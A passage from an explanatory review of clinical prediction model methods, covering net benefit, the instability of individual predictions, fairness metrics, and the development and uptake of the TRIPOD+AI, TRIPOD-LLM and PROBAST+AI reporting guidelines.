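where $TP$ is the number of treated patients who would have had the outcome, $FP$ is the number treated needlessly, and $z$ is the risk at which the doctor starts treatment. A surgeon who gives extra antibiotics at 15% accepts about 5.7 needless courses for each infection caught, so each needless course costs 0.176 of an infection. Take 1,000 new patients, 100 of whom will get an infection. With correct risks, suppose that 300 are at or above 15% and 70 of those get an infection. The net benefit is 70 − 230 × 0.176, or about 29 per 1,000. With the inflated risks, a prediction of 15% corresponds to a real risk of about 2%, and the surgeon might treat 900 patients, 99 of whom would have had an infection. That gives 99 − 801 × 0.176, or about −42. Treating nobody scores zero, so the hospital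 would do better without the model.

Some popular measures reward this mistake. Van Calster and colleagues check whether each one is "proper", meaning that a model with the correct risks gets the best expected score. The F1 score, which combines the share of infections flagged with the share of flags that are right, is not proper. With the common cut-off of 50%, the original formula would flag hardly anybody and score close to zero, while the rebalanced one would flag everybody with a real risk above 10% and score much better.

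Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that a miscalibrated model can still be clinically useful, which makes sense if the errors move few patients across the treatment threshold. Their main example is a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 people and tested on 38,642 others from the same trial. The medians they report, converted into risks, are about 13% for the patients who died and 2% for those who survived. The model clearly separates the two groups, but the c statistic alone wouldn't show a doctor that half of those who died had a predicted risk below 13%.

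### How far one patient's risk can move

All these measures describe a whole population. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Dhiman, Collins and others raised a problem with predictions for individual patients. The published model is one of many that could have existed. If the hospital had collected data from a different 200 patients, the same statisticians using the same method would have produced a different formula, and any given patient would have got a different risk estimate.

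The bootstrap imitates those other samples, which nobody can collect. The statisticians draw 200 records at random from their original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some patients appear twice and others not at all. They redevelop the model on the new sample, choosing the predictors again, and use it to predict the risk of every original patient. After a few hundred rounds, each patient has a few hundred predictions. If a patient's original risk was 20% and the new predictions run from 5% to 45%, a doctor shouldn't put much weight on the 20%. The check can't detect an unrepresentative dataset, since every new sample comes from the original data.

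Machine-learning researchers outside the network have taken this up. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, cite Riley and Collins's work and add a second source of variation: the random numbers that start and steer the training of a neural network. The two researchers, at the University of Virginia, trained each type of model 100 times on simulated patients and recorded the width of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's predictions. These are the results for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%:

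| Width of the range, in percentage points | Logistic regression | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of 500 patients each time | 26 | 39 | 49 |
| New sample of 5,000 patients each time | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Same 500 patients, new random numbers | 0 | 11 | 14 |

With 500 patients, all these models had an average accuracy between 73% and 74%, so the usual measures would not have distinguished them. Miller and Blume say that random numbers alone can cause as much variation as a new sample. In these simulations with 500 patients, random numbers caused a little over a quarter as much, which is still a lot given that they are unrelated to the patient. The comparison also favours regression, because Miller and Blume generated the data from a logistic model, which left little extra structure for the networks to capture.

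They then used data from the same heart attack trial as Riley. The networks were again less stable, but mostly for high-risk patients, whose estimated risks were far above the 7% decision threshold. Those estimates varied considerably without changing the patients' treatment.

Does it matter what other models might have said, if the hospital is going to use this one? Statisticians disagree. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, describe two views. On one, a model is a finished product, and a tester needs to know only how well it works. On the other, it is one output of a process with a lot of chance in it, and a tester should also ask how strong the evidence behind it is. They regard the views as complementary and split the uncertainty in any performance figure accordingly:

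$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance from the model} + \text{variance from the test sample}$$

In their case study, the model accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score (the average squared error of the predictions) and 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. Researchers who care about the slope would therefore gain little from a larger test set and more from a better model. Conventional confidence intervals include only the variance from the test data, so they are too narrow for anyone who also wants to account for variance from the model.

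### Large datasets, images and text

Machine-learning researchers have good reason to say that some of this doesn't fit their work. The larger network in the Virginia experiment had 33,841 parameters. Riley's formula would require about 2.9 million patients for it at an R² of 0.1, yet the network was as accurate as regression with 5,000. Counting parameters is clearly the wrong way to size a study for a neural network. Riley and colleagues don't recommend it, which is partly why they developed the simulation approach. But the network's predictions for individual patients still varied almost twice as much as the regression's, so 5,000 patients were enough for overall accuracy but perhaps not for stable individual predictions.

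Simulation is harder with images and free text because it needs a realistic population of predictors, which is feasible for age and blood pressure but much less so for scans or doctors' notes. It is also unclear what counts as the sample size for a model that has already learned from millions of other images. Miller and Blume acknowledge that retraining such a model hundreds of times may require too much computation. Learning curves are still possible, but they are a weaker tool because average performance can level off while individual predictions are still changing.

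Riley, Archer and colleagues regard their steps for external validation as the minimum for any model, however its developers built it. Researchers need only each patient's predicted risk and outcome to measure calibration and net benefit, so they can use both measures to test a neural network that reads scans as well as a regression model.

An average can be unreliable even when the dataset is large. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes work by Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT, which found that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the patients or other cases in a new setting.

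### Fairness between groups

An overall figure need not be an average of the figures for each group. For example, if two equally large groups of patients have infection risks of 20% and 5%, and a model gives everyone their group's risk, it cannot rank patients within either group, so the c statistic in each is 0.5. Over both groups together it is 0.67, because many of the pairs now contain one patient from each group.

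Matos, Collins's doctoral student, worked with Van Calster and other colleagues and led a review of the metrics proposed for measuring such differences. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025) found 62 metrics in 41 papers, and the journal version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), found 63 in 42. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care, and only one measures clinical usefulness. The reviewers also found little clinical validation of the metrics.

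Matos and colleagues advise first checking whether the recorded outcomes are themselves fair. In a well-known American case, a model underestimated how much care Black patients would need because its developers had used past spending as a stand-in for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. Such a model could predict spending equally well for everyone, so comparing its accuracy between groups would not reveal the problem. Where researchers distrust the outcomes, Matos and colleagues suggest considering metrics that don't use them, such as whether the model flags the same share of each group. However, if one group really is ill more often, even a perfect model would flag different shares and so fail this test.

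Where the outcomes are sound, the reviewers recommend comparing both the c statistic and calibration between groups, with a calibration plot for each group. They advise against several popular metrics, including equalised odds, which requires the same rates of correct and false alarms in every group. One problem is that requirements that sound fair can conflict. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a model flags 80% of the patients who get an infection and 20% of those who don't. If 20% of the first group get an infection, half of its flagged patients will get one. If 5% of the second group do, the share is 17%. The model meets equalised odds even though flagged patients' risk differs greatly between the groups.

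Matos and colleagues also doubt that equality should be the goal, since a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the group it serves best. They prefer a minimum standard that the model must meet for everybody. They don't say who should set the minimum, only that clinical relevance and known health disparities should guide it.

They find net benefit within each group the most promising metric, and *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) also examines it. It concerns decisions rather than statistics, but it needs care because a group with fewer infections has less to gain even from a perfect model.

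Most fairness metrics come without confidence intervals, although the groups that people worry about are often small. Riley has taken his sample size work in this direction. Riley, Collins and colleagues, in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculate how many patients a study needs for precise predictions for individuals and groups. For a logistic regression, the idea is

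$$\text{variance of a patient's predicted log-odds} \approx \frac{x^{\top} I^{-1} x}{n}$$

where $x$ holds the patient's characteristics and $I$ is the information that an average patient in the data contributes. The top of the fraction is larger for patients unlike most of the others, so their predictions are less certain even when the model treats everyone by the same equation. To halve the width of their intervals on this scale, a study with the same mix of patients would have to be four times as large.

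## How did the joint work become standards, and do researchers follow them?

These methods are of little use when a paper leaves out the number of patients, the handling of missing data or the model itself. Collins, Altman, Moons and Hans Reitsma began working on that problem in 2010 and developed the TRIPOD checklist in response. Thousands of papers now cite TRIPOD or its successors, but it is harder to establish how many follow the checklists' recommendations.

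### Three days in Oxford

The four searched the literature for advice on reporting prediction models and found 129 possible checklist items, according to *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). They merged these into 76, asked a group of experts to rate them online, and invited the experts to Oxford in June 2011 to debate the list in person. A blog post by Collins, *Opening up multivariable prediction models* (2011), describes the second day of the meeting. Trish Groves, the BMJ's deputy editor, doubted after the first session that the group would get through all 76 items, but they did, and cut 30 to 35 of them. Collins thought the remaining work might take up to two years, but it took three and a half.

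The 22-item checklist came out in several journals at once in January 2015. Editors from the BMJ, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and two other journals had taken part in the work, which probably made this easier to arrange. The checklist covers only reporting, but Collins and colleagues admit to an "implicit expectation" that authors have run suitable analyses.

### From 65 items to 27

By 2019 many new models were built with machine learning, and some kinds, such as random forests, can't be written as a short equation. That April the TRIPOD group announced in the *Lancet* that it would update its guideline. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) set out the plan in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. The plan began with the Oxford and Utrecht audits, followed by a Delphi survey and a consensus meeting.

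*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes how the guideline was developed. The steering group had eight members: Collins, Moons, Reitsma, Riley, Dhiman, Van Calster, Andrew Beam of Harvard and Xiaoxuan Liu of Birmingham. They drew up 65 candidate items, 37 of them about methods, from the 2015 checklist, other guidelines and the audits.

In the first round of the survey, in spring 2021, 170 people rated each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". An item passed if at least 70% rated it desirable or essential. The steering group dropped, merged or reworded the rest, and that winter 200 people, who could see the first round's totals, rated a revised list of 59. An item on patient and public involvement got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion and arranged an extra meeting with nine members of a patient group. In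 July 2022 Collins and Moons chaired an online meeting of 28 people, who discussed 17 of the items and had one minute to vote on each. The BMJ published the final list in April 2024, with 27 items in 52 parts, including patient involvement as item 19.

The 34 authors include Elizabeth Loder of the BMJ, Johan Ordish of the MHRA (the UK's medicines and devices regulator) and Naomi Lee of NICE (which advises the health service on what to use). Three others, Jennifer Camaradou, Emily Lam and Richard Parnell, are patient representatives.

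The survey panel came from 27 countries, but 179 of the 200 people in the second round were in Europe or North America, with ten in Asia and one in Africa. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined a large sample of prediction studies that cite the guidelines and found that 32% had a first author at a Chinese institution. Many of the people who use the checklist therefore had little say in it. Collins and colleagues also report that the extra patient meeting was their only departure from the protocol, but they did not use the five-point scale the protocol had specified. This discrepancy probably made no difference, though it resembles those the Oxford reviewers counted in other people's papers.

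The new checklist replaces the old one, which its authors say researchers should no longer use. Researchers who rebalance their data must now say why and how, and whether they corrected the predicted risks afterwards. Twelve of the 52 parts deal with fairness. Researchers must also provide the model in a form that others can run, such as code, and say whether their analysis code is available. They can satisfy several parts by reporting that they did not do something, such as prepare a protocol.

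### Two ratings instead of one

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) also updated the companion tool. Collins, Riley, Dhiman, van Smeden and Andaur Navarro were in the working group. The new version has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Reviewers rate the first part for quality and only the second for risk of bias, because bias here means systematic error in the reported performance.

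Suppose the invented hospital's formula, built on 20 infections and 30 characteristics, reaches a second hospital, where statisticians test it properly on 5,000 patients. The formula's development would get a poor rating, but the test could get a good one. Readers should then believe the test's result, which would probably be that the formula doesn't work. A single rating for the whole study would hide the difference in quality between the development and the test.

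### Language models

The TRIPOD+AI group did not consider large language models, which were only starting to spread while it worked. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap. Jack Gallifant is the first author and Danielle Bitterman is the last and corresponding author, so they appear to have led it. Collins is 22nd of 25 authors, next to Moons, which suggests that he and Moons advised on extending their own guideline and that others did most of the work.

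Unlike a regression model, the same language model can summarise a patient's notes, answer a letter or predict a death, and its answers change with the wording of the prompt and the version in use. Researchers following TRIPOD-LLM therefore report the model's name, version and last training date, how they wrote and chose their prompts, and who judged the answers. The checklist has 19 items divided into 50 parts. Every study must report 32 of these parts, and the others depend on the study's design or task. Gallifant and colleagues plan to revise the list regularly.

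CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies that assess chatbots' health advice. Researchers are already using it, for example in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026).

Uptake of TRIPOD-LLM looks slow so far. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight studies, of which one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models (TRIPOD-LLM) and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) scored studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that details of data and prompts were often missing. Many of those studies were probably under way before the guideline appeared in January 2025, so the researchers could hardly have followed it.

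### Who cites the guidelines, and who shares code

By August 2025, PubMed listed 6,762 papers citing TRIPOD and 411 citing TRIPOD+AI. Sounack and colleagues, who include Collins and Moons, used a language model to read the 5,251 citing papers they could retrieve in full. About a quarter of these did not develop, test or update a prediction model, which left 3,967 that did. Citation counts alone therefore overstate the use of the guidelines.

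Of the 468 eligible papers from 2025, 356 cited only the 2015 checklist, even though its replacement came out in April 2024. Some of these papers were perhaps finished before then, but it is unlikely that most were.

Only 482 of the 3,967 papers (12.2%) shared their code. In 2025 the figure was 29.7% (30 of 101) among papers citing TRIPOD+AI and 11.8% (42 of 356) among those citing TRIPOD, a gap too wide to put down to chance. The guideline may explain the difference, since TRIPOD+AI has an item on code and the 2015 checklist does not.

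But researchers chose which guideline to cite, and those who cite the newer one may be more computational and used to posting code regardless of the checklist. They may also publish in different journals. In the four journals with the highest code-sharing rates, *Nature Communications*, *npj Digital Medicine*, *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine*, 46 of 80 papers shared code, and all four give authors guidance on doing so. These journals could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it, since at those rates about 40 of the 101 TRIPOD+AI papers would have had to appear in them to account for the whole gap.

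If TRIPOD+AI changed nobody's habits, and people who already shared code simply switched to citing the newer guideline, the rate of code sharing would be high among papers that cite it, but the overall rate would stay the same. The overall rate went from 14.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, a difference that could easily be chance. The figures fit this explanation about as well as they fit a guideline that works. A trial in which journals enforced the code-sharing item for randomly chosen submissions would settle the question better than any number of citations.

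Shared code is often hard to run as well. Sounack and colleagues examined 380 repositories. Four in five had a README file, but only about half had one that explained the code's purpose and expected output. 22% specified which versions of other software the code needs, and 4% included tests. The language model's judgements matched those of human readers perfectly on whether a README existed but less well on whether the documentation was adequate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Practice across the field is probably worse, because everyone in the sample had at least heard of TRIPOD.

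The review is the first stage of TRIPOD-Code, a planned extension covering how to document and organise the code behind a prediction model. Its protocol appeared in February 2026, with Tom Pollard of MIT as first author and Collins as last.

### Has reporting improved?

A direct way to test a guideline is to compare papers from before and after it. Sounack and colleagues cite a 2020 study of this kind as evidence that TRIPOD has helped to improve methods, but that study was preliminary, according to its title, and Collins and Moons were among its authors. The audits are less encouraging. Four years after TRIPOD, the typical machine-learning paper still reported only about 40% of the items. That alone doesn't prove TRIPOD failed, since the figure might have been lower without it.

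Researchers have barely begun to measure adherence to TRIPOD+AI. In December 2025, de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues published *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which presents a scoring system that lets reviewers in different fields measure completeness of reporting in the same way. Collins and Moons are again co-authors.

Journals could do more to enforce the standards. According to Gallifant and colleagues, many recommend TRIPOD, often in their instructions to authors. Enforcing it requires an editor to check the completed checklist against the manuscript. The TRIPOD+AI group asks editors to require the completed checklist and use it. Some journals have gone further on code. The editors of *npj Digital Medicine*, for example, reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable. But of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the code-sharing review, 17 had published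 none with code.

The TRIPOD+AI group also suggests that regulators use the checklist when companies submit prediction software for approval. One author of the guideline was from the MHRA, but this does not commit the agency to using it. A year later, Moons and colleagues described the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated".

### What a finished checklist is worth

Complete reporting would not fix the model from the hospital with 20 infections, but some reporting items do give authors a reason to design their studies better. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to justify that they had enough patients. The hospital could not honestly do so, though it could still write a vague sentence and mark the item as complete.

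Some users of the CHART checklist recognize that completing it does not validate their method of evaluation. Researchers who tested chatbots on questions about mouth ulcers said this in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), after filling in the checklist.

PROBAST+AI is supposed to supply the judgement that TRIPOD+AI leaves out, but reviewers don't use it consistently. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with 18 questions, which are just the ones on evaluation, although all nine studies it reviewed had also developed a model. *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection* (2026), a review of liver cancer models, says that PROBAST+AI only adds guidance to the 2019 version, but Moons and colleagues say that it replaces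 that version. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) used ChatGPT for preliminary ratings, which the reviewers checked, and published one set of ratings per study instead of two. *Artificial intelligence for early prediction of gestational diabetes mellitus and preeclampsia* (2026) used the 2019 version more than a year after its replacement appeared.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose not to use the new tool in *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* because they wanted their results to be comparable with earlier reviews. They also expected that the ratings would mostly reflect missing information, since many of the 26 studies were older than the tool and did not report what it covers, such as safeguards against leakage. Missing information is itself a finding, and reviewers can rate a study "unclear" without calling it biased, but "unclear" ratings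 don't help a doctor choose a model.

*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review by Yimer, Belsti and colleagues (2026), suggests that the worry was reasonable. They used PROBAST+AI to assess 20 models for women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In one passage they report that the overall risk of bias in evaluation was unclear for 80% of the models and high for 15%. In a later passage they report 45% unclear, 15% high and 40% low, and in the abstract they describe the risk as generally low. These statements can't all be right. The review appeared in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, which Collins and Moons edit, so even reviewers and editors close to the tool's developers can have difficulty with it.

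The tool has existed only since March 2025, and some reviewers have used it without trouble, so it would be unfair to blame it for all of this. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) first sorted the models by whether a study had developed them, evaluated them or both, then rated development and evaluation separately, as the tool's designers intended. Worked examples and some training might be enough for reviewers who have struggled with it.

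### More checklists and more models

Since 2015 TRIPOD has gained versions for abstracts, data from several hospitals, reviews, study protocols and language models, and a version for code is coming. Collins and colleagues list eight guidelines for health research with AI, including TRIPOD+AI. A team that uses a language model to predict infections from doctors' notes at five hospitals might reasonably consult three or four documents before starting to write. The group's defence is that it merged guidelines where it could. One checklist now covers both regression and machine learning, and users of TRIPOD-LLM can skip the parts that don't apply. Busy researchers may still give up, or cite a guideline without reading any of them.

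The number of prediction models keeps growing. Researchers published at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic, and models built on the SEER cancer registry have also multiplied. A reporting guideline was unlikely to stop this, and a completed checklist may even help a formulaic paper look respectable. Li and colleagues found nine studies from 2022 to 2024 of models that predict death in patients with sepsis and kidney injury. All nine teams were in China and used the same American intensive-care database, and five never tested their models on outside data. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to cite existing models and explain why they developed another, but a sentence or two could meet that requirement.
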